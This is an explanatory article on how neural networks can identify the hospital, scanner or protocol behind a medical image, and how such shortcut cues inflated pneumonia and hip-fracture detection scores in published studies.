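# Neural networks that identify scanner, hospital and acquisition settings from medical images

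## How the machine and the hospital leave traces in a medical image

A medical image depends on the machine, settings and software used to make it, as well as on the patient's body. Two hospitals that X-ray the same chest will therefore store slightly different files. Neural networks, the pattern-learning programs behind most current image-reading software, can often use these differences to identify the hospital or scanner from the image alone. If one hospital treats sicker people than another, a network trained to detect disease can raise its score by recognising the hospital, but this stops helping when other hospitals use the software.

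Researchers have studied this problem in X-rays, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), computed tomography (CT) and microscope slides. In this research, the *site* is the hospital, clinic or research centre that made the image. The *protocol* is the settings that staff choose for a scan. An *acquisition signature* is any pattern that comes from how the image was made and processed, rather than from the patient's anatomy or disease.

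### From exposure to stored file

To make a chest radiograph, a radiographer places the patient between an X-ray tube and a detector, narrows the beam to the chest (collimation), and picks a tube voltage and a dose. Bone stops more of the beam than lung does, and the detector turns the radiation that gets through into a grid of numbers. The image also depends on local habits, such as how patients stand, how wide the beam is, and how much radiation the department uses. On film, a higher dose gave a darker picture. Digital systems adjust the brightness automatically, but more radiation at the detector means less noise, as *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing* explains. A department's usual dose therefore affects how grainy its images are.

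The detector also leaves a trace, because its elements do not all respond equally to the same radiation. *Study on Construction of a Medical X-Ray Direct Digital Radiography System*, which describes a camera-based machine, puts a "flat-field correction" for this unevenness first in the processing chain. Forensic analysts exploit the same kind of flaw in ordinary photographs. *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (2025) describes sensor noise as a fingerprint unique to each camera. It is less clear whether diagnostic networks pick up such fine patterns in radiographs, since they usually work on heavily shrunken copies.

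A digital detector covers such a wide range of intensities that the raw image appears to lack contrast even after correction, according to *Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality*. The manufacturer's software then adds contrast, typically by stretching some tones and sharpening edges. DICOM (2022), the file standard for medical images, distinguishes images "for processing", which have had only the detector correction, from images "for presentation", which are ready for a reader. It does not specify what the software did to produce either kind. According to the standard, detectors and algorithms are too diverse for such parameters to be worth standardising, and a site may substitute its own processing. Researchers cannot simply convert the pixel values back to a common scale, because radiograph pixels typically have no calibrated physical unit, as *Zero-Shot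 Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs* notes. Differences in local contrast can therefore persist even after every image is rescaled to the same range.

People also add some marks on purpose. Radiographers place metal letters in the beam to show left and right, and some systems print text into the pixels. DICOM (2024) has a field that records whether an image contains enough burned-in text to identify the patient and the date. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, found that such marks in chest radiographs are mostly in the top two corners, and covered those corners with black squares before running their experiments.

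After images leave the hospital, whoever prepares a research collection may also crop, resize and compress them. Of the four large public chest X-ray collections that Dack and Dai compared, two came as PNG files, which keep every pixel value, and two as JPEG files, which lose fine detail and show a characteristic blocky pattern. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that JPEG compression and camera model affect which photographs a general-purpose network represents as similar.

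CT values have a physical scale, but a computer reconstructs each slice from many X-ray measurements, and the reconstruction method, tube settings and slice thickness all change the result (Breger, Biguri and colleagues, 2025, *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*). In MRI, the brightness scale is arbitrary, and the image depends on the strength of the magnet, the receiving coils and timing settings such as the echo time. For tissue slides, a laboratory cuts and stains the specimen before a scanner photographs it, so the image carries traces of both the laboratory's dyes and the scanner's optics and colour processing.

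### Training and scoring a site classifier

A site classifier is an ordinary image classifier trained on images labeled by source instead of by diagnosis, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network outputs a probability for every source, and training adjusts its internal weights to raise the probability of the correct one. Researchers then measure its accuracy on images they held back from training. With four equally represented sources, random guessing gives 25% accuracy. If one hospital supplied 90% of the images, always naming that hospital would give 90%, so careful researchers balance the sources or average the accuracy over them. A variant called a *probe* takes less computation because it leaves an existing network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its internal features.

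A site classifier must be tested on images from patients who do not appear in its training data. Otherwise, it can identify the hospital by recognising the patient, and its score no longer measures how well it detects the hospital's traces in the image. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest radiographs show the same person, using 112,120 images from 30,805 people. It was right about 96% of the time, with an AUC of 0.994.

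AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard score for diagnostic models. Draw one diseased patient and one healthy patient at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the diseased one the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of diseased > score of healthy) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For a site classifier, images from one site take the place of the diseased patients, and images from the other sites that of the healthy ones.

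A model can achieve a respectable AUC for disease by identifying only the hospital an image came from. In an invented example, two hospitals contribute equal numbers of images, and 30% of patients at hospital A have the disease, compared with 5% at hospital B. A model gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. About 86% of the diseased patients come from A, but only 42% of the healthy ones do, so the model's AUC is 0.72 on the combined images. Within either hospital, where every image gets the same score, its AUC is exactly 0.5.

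### Name That Dataset

Guessing an image's source became well known as a task through work on ordinary photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) sampled 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used to train object recognition, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". It got 39% right, where chance was 8%, partly because the collections differed in subject matter, with one tending to show city streets and another single objects. But when they used only cars cut out from five collections, the classifier still reached 61% against a chance of 20%. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another tended to show racing cars. Because of such differences, a car recogniser's precision score fell on average from 53.4% on the collection it was trained on to 27.5%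 on the others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming an image's source dataset, using modern networks and three large internet collections whose makers had aimed for variety. With a million training images from each collection, the network named the source of 84.7% of held-out images. Twenty volunteers with machine-learning backgrounds, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%, where chance was 33.3%. As a control, Liu and He drew three fake datasets at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. It could perfectly memorise up to some thousands of training images per set, but it scored at chance on new images. A high score on held-out images therefore requires some real difference between the sources.

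It is harder to say what kind of difference between the collections the network detects. Liu and He added noise to the images, blurred them, distorted their colours and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces such as compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The collections contain photographs of different original sizes, and resizing them all to one format leaves different traces. When they gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, the networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to that collection. Shrinking every photograph to the same small size and then enlarging it cut accuracy from around 85% to around 70%.

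They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again, and got 88–89% accuracy. That result is less decisive than it looks, because the difference also contains the fine edges of real objects. Resizing seems to explain a good part of the original result, but probably not all of it, since 70% is still twice chance.

Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each of four chest X-ray collections, gave them all the same file format, compression setting and size, and kept each patient's images on one side of the train-test split. Their best network identified which collection an image came from about 99% of the time. Equalising the files at the end cannot undo the effects of earlier resizing or compression, so differences in how the collections were prepared could still have helped the network. Dack and Dai then replaced every radiograph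 with thin white outlines of the lungs, heart and other structures on a black background. This removed the original file's grain, contrast curve and compression blocks, but the network still identified the collection 88.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

So shape helps identify a collection. Differences in shape could come from how the hospital positions patients and frames images, from quirks of the software that drew the outlines, or from the patients themselves. The lungs fill more of the picture in the Spanish collection than in the three American ones, but average lung area cannot show whether the difference comes from the patients or the radiographers. Networks can also detect patient characteristics that doctors do not expect to be visible in an image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models detected patients' race from chest X-rays, while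 body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. A network could therefore perfectly distinguish two hospitals that have identical scanners but serve different communities. This makes a site classifier's accuracy an upper limit on what it learned about machines. Separating the effects of scanners and patients requires images of the same patients, or of closely matched ones, from different scanners.

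### Shortcut, confounding and acquisition shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives clear terms for the harmful differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, X is the image the scanner makes of it, and Y is the diagnosis. *Acquisition shift* is a change in P(X | Z), the way a given anatomy becomes an image. *Population shift* is a change in P(Z), the anatomy of the patients who are scanned, and *prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y), the share of them who have the disease. In practice, these shifts occur together. The paper gives the example of a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a 3-tesla research scanner, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and patients of other ages.

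Castro and colleagues use *confounding* to mean that two things share a common cause. A hospital is often such a cause, because it determines which scanner makes the image, and its location and referring doctors influence how many of its patients are ill. When researchers pool data from several hospitals, scanner traces become statistically linked to disease, although neither causes the other. Researchers can also create this link themselves by taking sick cases from one collection and healthy cases from another. Castro and colleagues would classify this as selection bias, but in both cases a network can learn to rely on traces of acquisition instead of signs of disease.

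A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and stops doing so when the link between the two changes. The best-known medical example, which *AI pitfalls and what not to do* mentions, is a set of pneumonia models that learned to identify where a chest X-ray came from. Shortcuts and acquisition shift can occur separately. A model may fail on a new scanner without using a shortcut, because the scanner's images differ from the training images. If a hospital starts using a scanner for routine check-ups after years of reserving it for emergencies, a model that relies on a shortcut may fail even though it was trained on images from that scanner.

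### Presence, use and harm

There are three separate questions about an acquisition signature: whether it is present in the image or in a model's internal features, whether a diagnostic model uses it, and whether that use harms anyone. A site classifier or a probe tests only for presence. A network's features can carry a great deal of information that doesn't affect its final diagnosis, so showing use takes a further experiment on the diagnostic model itself. Harm depends on where the model is used. As long as one hospital really has more disease, recognising it improves the average score, but also raises the risk estimate of every healthy person there. At a hospital where the signature's link to disease is absent or reversed, the average score suffers too.

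In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a detector trained on a Canadian breast screening collection by adding abnormal cases from two outside collections, one of scanned films and one of digital images from China. All the normal cases came from the Canadian collection, so every outside image in the training data was abnormal. A probe told the three collections apart with an average AUC of 0.9998 despite identical preprocessing, so the images clearly carried traces of their origin. The detector's AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.620 after both outside collections were added to the training data.

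Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues infer that the added cases pushed the detector towards recognising the source, but they did not test this directly, and one of their own results fits poorly with it. They also scored the detectors on mixed test sets in which, again, every outside image was abnormal. A detector that relied heavily on origin should have identified those outside cases easily, yet the AUC was only about 0.65. A simpler possibility is that training on the outside collections, which contain many plainly visible tumours, made the detector worse at finding the faint ones that screening turns up. Deciding between the two explanations would take an experiment that alters the traces of origin in a mammogram without changing the breast tissue.

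## Identifying the hospital from chest radiographs, and what it did to pneumonia detection

Researchers can also test whether a detector relies on an image's origin by changing how well the origin predicts the disease, without altering the images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. They also measured how well a network could identify the hospital, and how well pneumonia detectors worked at hospitals that had supplied none of their training images.

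The largest set was the public collection of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a research hospital in Maryland, with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396 images of 12,904 patients, and a network of hospitals in Indiana supplied 3,807 images of 3,683 patients. Labels taken from radiologists' written reports marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Every score from Indiana has a wide margin of error because only 39 images there were marked as pneumonia.

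Some of the gap probably reflects real differences between the patients. Mount Sinai patients were 63 on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients.

Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and used DenseNet-121, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs. They held back 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for testing. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only for external testing.

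### Naming the hospital and the department

The hospital classifier correctly identified 99.95% of the test images from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai, with 14 errors across the 30,450 images. Its accuracy was 95.6% for Indiana, which had far fewer training images.

Zech and colleagues tested which parts of the radiograph revealed the hospital. The network's last layer forms a seven-by-seven grid over the image, and they computed the hospital probability from each of the 49 cells separately. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% probability, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. The corners gave especially strong evidence, and maps of individual images highlighted the metal left-right marker. The marker made the task easy, but the network didn't need it because most other parts of the image also indicated the right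 hospital.

Such maps can make the evidence look more widespread than it is, because each cell in the last layer draws on a large area of the image around it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test by giving a network only a small patch of each radiograph. The images came from four public collections: the NIH one, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. From a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre, the network identified the right collection 73% of the time, where chance is 25%. It distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy.

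A patch that small shows almost no anatomy, so the network must have used brightness, contrast or fine texture. Dack and Dai tested brightness alone by randomly shuffling all the pixels in each radiograph, which preserves only the mix of light and dark values. Their network still scored 62.5% at identifying the same four collections. However, the near-perfect split in Compton and colleagues' test matches the file formats, since MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert came as JPEG files and the other two as PNG. The network may therefore have detected how curators prepared the files more than how hospitals took the X-rays. Zech and colleagues also list image compression among the possible clues in their data.

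Zech and colleagues trained a second network to tell whether a portable radiograph from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. File preparation for public release cannot explain this result, because all the images came from the same hospital. The researchers found the reason when they later looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network trained and tested within one hospital can still find a link between machine and disease.

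### Pneumonia detection inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia detector on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are their AUCs on test images:

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
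| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The two single-hospital detectors each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither detector's score in Indiana differed significantly from its score at its own hospital, but with 39 cases there, only a large drop would have been detectable.

The detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, about the same as the detectors trained there alone. It scored higher in Indiana, at 0.815, which looks like a drop only in comparison with its pooled score of 0.931. The pooled score is higher because it also counts pairs in which the diseased patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. The detector can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

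A hospital that relied on the pooled score would get more false alarms than it expected. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the detector caught 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images, the detector raised a false alarm for 29% of the people without pneumonia. Among Mount Sinai patients alone the figure was 55%, and at the NIH and in Indiana it was 77%.

### What the hospital alone can score

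If a model scores images only by hospital and ranks the high-rate hospital higher, its AUC depends on just two numbers: p, the share of diseased images that come from the high-rate hospital, and q, the share of healthy images that do. "Healthy" here means without the disease in question. Suppose we draw one diseased and one healthy image at random.

- With probability p(1 − q), the diseased image comes from the high-rate hospital and the healthy one from the other, so the model ranks them correctly.
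- With probability (1 − p)q, it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- With probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), both come from the same hospital, so their scores tie.

Adding the correct pairs and half of the ties gives:

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2

If both hospitals have the same disease rate, p equals q and the AUC is 0.5, so recognising the hospital does not raise the score on a test set balanced in this way. If all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, the AUC is 1.

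Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two large collections, so p is 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 other images, so q is 0.201. The formula gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for a model that ranked the test images purely by hospital. The results differ slightly because pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the whole Mount Sinai set. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 35.7% of those test images showed pneumonia, which brings the formula to 0.860. The hospital-only model scored higher than the pneumonia detectors did within either hospital.

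The formula can be extended to a model that places every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and then also tries to rank the images within each hospital by signs of disease. Pairs from the same hospital now count at that hospital's own AUC instead of one half:

AUC = p(1 − q) + pq × AUC(Mount Sinai) + (1 − p)(1 − q) × AUC(NIH)

In the test set, p is about 0.919 and q about 0.198. With the joint detector's AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, the result is 0.931, the pooled score Zech and colleagues reported. Other patterns could give the same score, so this doesn't prove that the detector sorted the images so strictly. But about 74% of all pairs match a Mount Sinai pneumonia with a healthy NIH image, and the detector had to rank at least 97% of those pairs correctly to reach 0.931.

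It may not have done all of this by recognising the hospital. The detector trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled images, higher than on either hospital's images alone. It was trained on no NIH images, so it could not have learned that pneumonia is rare there. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, or some property of the NIH images happened to lower their scores.

### Changing the pneumonia rates

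Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets to test whether a detector learns to use the hospital when pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal rates in men and women. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The AUCs in the "hospital alone" column below come from the formula above, and the others are from Zech and colleagues.

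| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Detector, both hospitals pooled | Detector, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled AUC rose with the imbalance in both directions, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the detectors used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It rose from 0.739 to 0.849 when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from the NIH. It should have fallen if the detectors had only been responding to how sick Mount Sinai's patients looked.

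The evidence of harm elsewhere is weaker. Every detector trained on unequal rates scored significantly lower in Indiana than on its own pooled test set, and the one trained on equal rates did not. But those tests don't compare the detectors with each other, and the detectors' Indiana scores have wide, overlapping 95% intervals, such as 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme Mount Sinai dataset and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. Changing the rates also changed where the pneumonia cases came from. In the most extreme datasets, 99% of them came from a single hospital, so the detector may have done worse in Indiana partly because it was trained on a narrower range of pneumonia.

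In the natural data, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, yet the detector trained on all the images from both had the best Indiana score, 0.815. The two full collections contain almost 16,000 pneumonia images, compared with about 1,000 in each artificial dataset. The extra examples may have helped the detector more than the shortcut hurt it.

### What the pneumonia labels mean

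The pneumonia labels were made differently for each of the three hospital systems. Curators in Indiana read the reports and assigned labels by hand, while a program with handwritten rules labeled the NIH reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labeled 405 reports themselves and trained a simple program to label the rest from the words and word pairs in each report. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, says that this trained program found 34 of the 41 test reports that the researchers had marked as pneumonia and correctly labeled 74 of the other 81 as negative.

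The researchers' own labels for those 122 reports also gave Mount Sinai a pneumonia rate of 34%, so the program's errors do not explain why the rate was high. The labelling rule may partly explain it. The researchers counted a report as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the ones used for the NIH and Indiana. "Pneumonia" therefore meant something different at each hospital, and a network that recognised the hospital could predict the label better even if the patients were equally ill. Zech and colleagues say they could not determine how much of the gap came from the patients and how much from the labels.

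Report-based labels may also fail to match the image. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 20 images labeled as pneumonia from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with only 15% to 45% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. Some of this reflects disagreement about faint signs, as the two radiologists also differed with each other on about a fifth of all the images they reviewed. But the original written reports supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 CheXpert images, across all diagnoses, where at least one radiologist rejected the label. The sample is small, and these collections used a different labeling program from the ones in Zech and colleagues' study. Still, the results suggest that an AUC calculated against such labels may not accurately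 measure how well a network finds pneumonia.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

The usual advice for a model that fails at a new hospital is to add that hospital's images to the training data. Compton and colleagues tested this advice on the four public collections. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second hospital. They tested both networks on images from both hospitals, and divided the test images into four groups, diseased and healthy from each hospital. They scored each network by its accuracy in its worst group, because average accuracy can be high even when a network gets nearly every image in one group wrong.

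Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

They attribute this to confounding, because the merged collections had different disease rates. The rule "images from the high-rate hospital are diseased and images from the low-rate hospital are healthy" gives the correct label for diseased patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and the wrong label for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose for the patients this rule labels correctly and fell for the rest. Adding a hospital also tended to do more harm when the disease was rarer there than at the original hospital. The NIH collection, which has low rates of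 most of the diseases, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of the combinations that added it.

The balance of diseased and healthy images may also explain some of this. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "diseased" and "healthy", and adding many healthy images can make a network less likely to label any image diseased, at either hospital. That alone would lower accuracy in the diseased groups. The check on which patients gained and lost accuracy does not fully rule this out, because each side of the comparison includes both diseased and healthy patients. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, and in Zech and colleagues' study, pooling the hospitals hardly changed the AUC within either one. A network can therefore rank patients about as well as before and still miss more of the sick ones at a particular hospital.

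Compton and colleagues also tested whether the disease networks had hospital information available. They trained separate probes for diseased and healthy images, so that differences in disease rates between hospitals could not help. The probes distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images the network had never seen in training. Similar probes for disease were only 70% to 80% accurate. The networks evidently retain differences between hospitals even when training does not reward this.

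The obvious remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy images from the low-rate hospital until the rates match. In the 47 combinations where adding a second hospital had done harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45, but the result beat training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those. Balancing also worsened results in 26 of the 61 combinations where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discards data. Compton and colleagues recommend it as an option to test rather than a reliable cure.

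### Later tests at outside hospitals

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, reported a similar pattern for five other chest findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR scored an average AUC of 0.85 on its own test images and 0.73 on CheXpert. A network trained on a mixture of MIMIC-CXR and NIH images also scored 0.85 on its own test images, but 0.69 on CheXpert. But the mixed set was less than half the size of MIMIC-CXR, so the extra drop may not be due to the mixing.

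They then trained networks on radiographs with all the pixels shuffled. These still reached an AUC of 0.63 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on the mixed set. The mix of light and dark in an image could carry some real information about disease, since fluid makes the lungs look whiter. But both networks scored only 0.50 on shuffled CheXpert images, so what they had learned did not help at another hospital.

Rafferty and Rajan report much larger losses. They trained seven kinds of network on each of the four public collections and tested them on the other three. One network scored 0.879 on MIMIC-CXR but only 0.501 on CheXpert, which is chance. Differences between the hospitals probably don't explain the whole drop, because Ong Ly and colleagues got 0.73 for the same pair of collections, though for a slightly different list of findings. Results also varied widely between similar networks. Of two trained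 on CheXpert, one scored 0.880 on PadChest and the other 0.543. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network on a single collection, so none could have learned which of the four hospitals had more disease. The losses must have other causes, such as unfamiliar images, different patients and labels, or shortcuts within the training hospital.

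## Scanner model, order priority and fracture in hip radiographs

Hospital staff do not assign patients to scanners at random, which can create links between machine and disease like the one Zech and colleagues found inside Mount Sinai. Someone who arrives by ambulance after a fall gets an urgent X-ray on the emergency department's machine, while someone with a slowly worsening ache may wait for an outpatient appointment. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a network could detect the scanner and the urgency of the scan from Mount Sinai hip X-rays, and whether its fracture predictions depended on them.

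The researchers collected 23,602 radiographs of 9,024 patients, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. A program that read the radiologists' reports labeled 3% of the images as showing a fracture. They trained on 17,587 images, 572 with a fracture, and tested on 5,970 images of other patients, 207 with a fracture.

### What the radiographs revealed

The researchers tried to predict 20 variables from each image: fracture, five patient traits, and 14 "hospital process" variables, which describe how the hospital handled the examination. The patient traits were age, sex, body-mass index, whether the X-ray request mentioned pain, and whether it mentioned a recent fall. The hospital process variables included the scanner's model and manufacturer, the department, the date, the order's priority, the technician, the radiation dose, and the waiting times before and after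 the X-ray.

Badgeley and colleagues predicted each target with a probe on an existing network instead of training a full network for each one. They shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels and fed it to Inception-v3, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, which turned it into 2,048 numbers. They condensed these into ten numbers that captured the main ways the radiographs differed. For each target, they then fitted a simple statistical model to the ten numbers.

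All 20 predictors beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. The researchers made every variable binary by keeping only the two most common values of variables such as scanner model and splitting numerical variables at the median. The predictor therefore separated the two most common scanner models perfectly, but was not tested on telling all 12 apart.

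A variable can be predictable from an image without leaving its own trace there. The predictors even did better than chance at estimating how long a radiologist would take to interpret the X-ray, which depends on events after the image was made. They must have used something correlated with the delay, such as the department or the patient's condition. The same probably applies to order priority, since urgent requests tend to come from particular departments with their own machines.

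Fifteen of the 19 other variables were significantly associated with fracture. Badgeley and colleagues therefore also predicted fracture from the records alone, using only information available at the time of the X-ray. Patient traits gave an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the image. Hospital process variables, which describe how the hospital handled the examination, predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve that score.

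### Matching fractures with similar patients

To find out whether the image predictor detected fractures or only the circumstances around them, the researchers left the predictor unchanged and chose different patients to test it on:

1. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set.
2. They chose which variables to balance: age and sex, all five patient traits, or the patient traits and hospital process variables together.
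3. They measured how much each non-fracture case differed from each fracture case on those variables, using Gower's method, which can combine numbers and categories. A difference in age counts as a fraction of the full age range. A category such as scanner model counts as 0 if it is the same and 1 if it differs. The average of these values is the overall difference.
4. They paired each fracture image with the most similar non-fracture image still available, and removed that image from the pool so that they could not use it twice.

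They also made a comparison set by picking non-fracture images at random. In a perfectly matched set, fractures are as common among urgent orders as among routine ones, so recognising an urgent order doesn't help a model predict fracture. An earlier version of the study, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), gives the counts used for the last two columns below.

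| How the non-fracture images were chosen | AUC | Fractures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

The fracture images are the same in every row, and the cut-off score hardly changed, so the predictor caught about three quarters of the fractures each time. But its false alarms nearly tripled. It gave high scores to people without fractures if they resembled the fracture patients and the hospital had X-rayed them in similar circumstances.

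### Whether these variables drove the predictions

Badgeley and colleagues infer that the predictor's ability came mainly from patient and hospital process variables. The 95% interval for the last AUC is 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with a weak ability to detect fractures but too low for a small sample to explain the drop from the original 0.78. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats every image as independent, while the 411 images in the fully matched set came from only 186 patients (the random set had 275).

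Matching also makes the task harder, but age does not explain the drop in AUC. Patients in the fully matched set were older than those in the random set, with an average age of 74 rather than 67, and more of them had recently fallen. Old hips often have thin bone and worn joints, which could make fractures harder to see. But matching on age and sex alone raised the average age to 75 and barely changed the AUC.

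Epidemiologists also worry about "overmatching". According to *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, matching can select controls that resemble the cases in the factor under study, which pushes the measured association towards zero. In hip X-rays, patients with urgent orders may often hold an injured leg in a similar way, whether or not it is broken. Matching on priority would then remove a real but indirect sign of fracture. But a predictor that could detect the break itself should still have beaten chance.

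The experiment does not show as clearly how much each kind of variable contributed. Badgeley and colleagues did not report a test set balanced on hospital process variables alone. Matching on patients' symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners, so the scanners may account for part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67. The predictor may also have relied partly on anatomy, such as an elderly patient's thin bones, rather than on an acquisition signature.

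However, adding the image to the combined patient and hospital records raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that the image did more than duplicate the records. It may have filled gaps in them, since the department was missing for about a third of the images, or it may have contained a little information about the fractures themselves.

The predictor's design made fractures hard to learn. The scanner model explained 59% of the variation in the first of the ten numbers that condensed each image, and predicted eight of the ten better than any other variable did. A thin fracture line changes few pixels, so condensing the image may have discarded it while keeping traces of the scanner. The report-based labels were also imperfect, since a fracture may not be visible in every image covered by a report. Badgeley and colleagues chose this simple design to compare many predictors, and suggest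 that the small number of fracture examples may have led the predictor to rely on other clues.

Badgeley and colleagues also applied their matching to a better-trained hip-fracture network, which William Gale and colleagues had developed at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass, but the network also had much better material to learn from. Its training set had 4,861 fracture images, and a separate network cropped each X-ray to the hip joint before the fracture network examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping also removes most markers and printed text.

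Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues later tested the Adelaide network on 81 hip images from Stanford in California (*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, 2022). Its AUC was 0.980, compared with 0.994 on 400 images from Adelaide. The network is very unlikely to have scored this well in another country by relying on how Adelaide assigns patients to scanners. *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019), another hip-fracture study that cropped the images, reported a network that was 93.8% accurate and did at least as well as specialist doctors. Networks can therefore learn to recognize hip fractures, and the Mount Sinai result should not be generalized to all of them.

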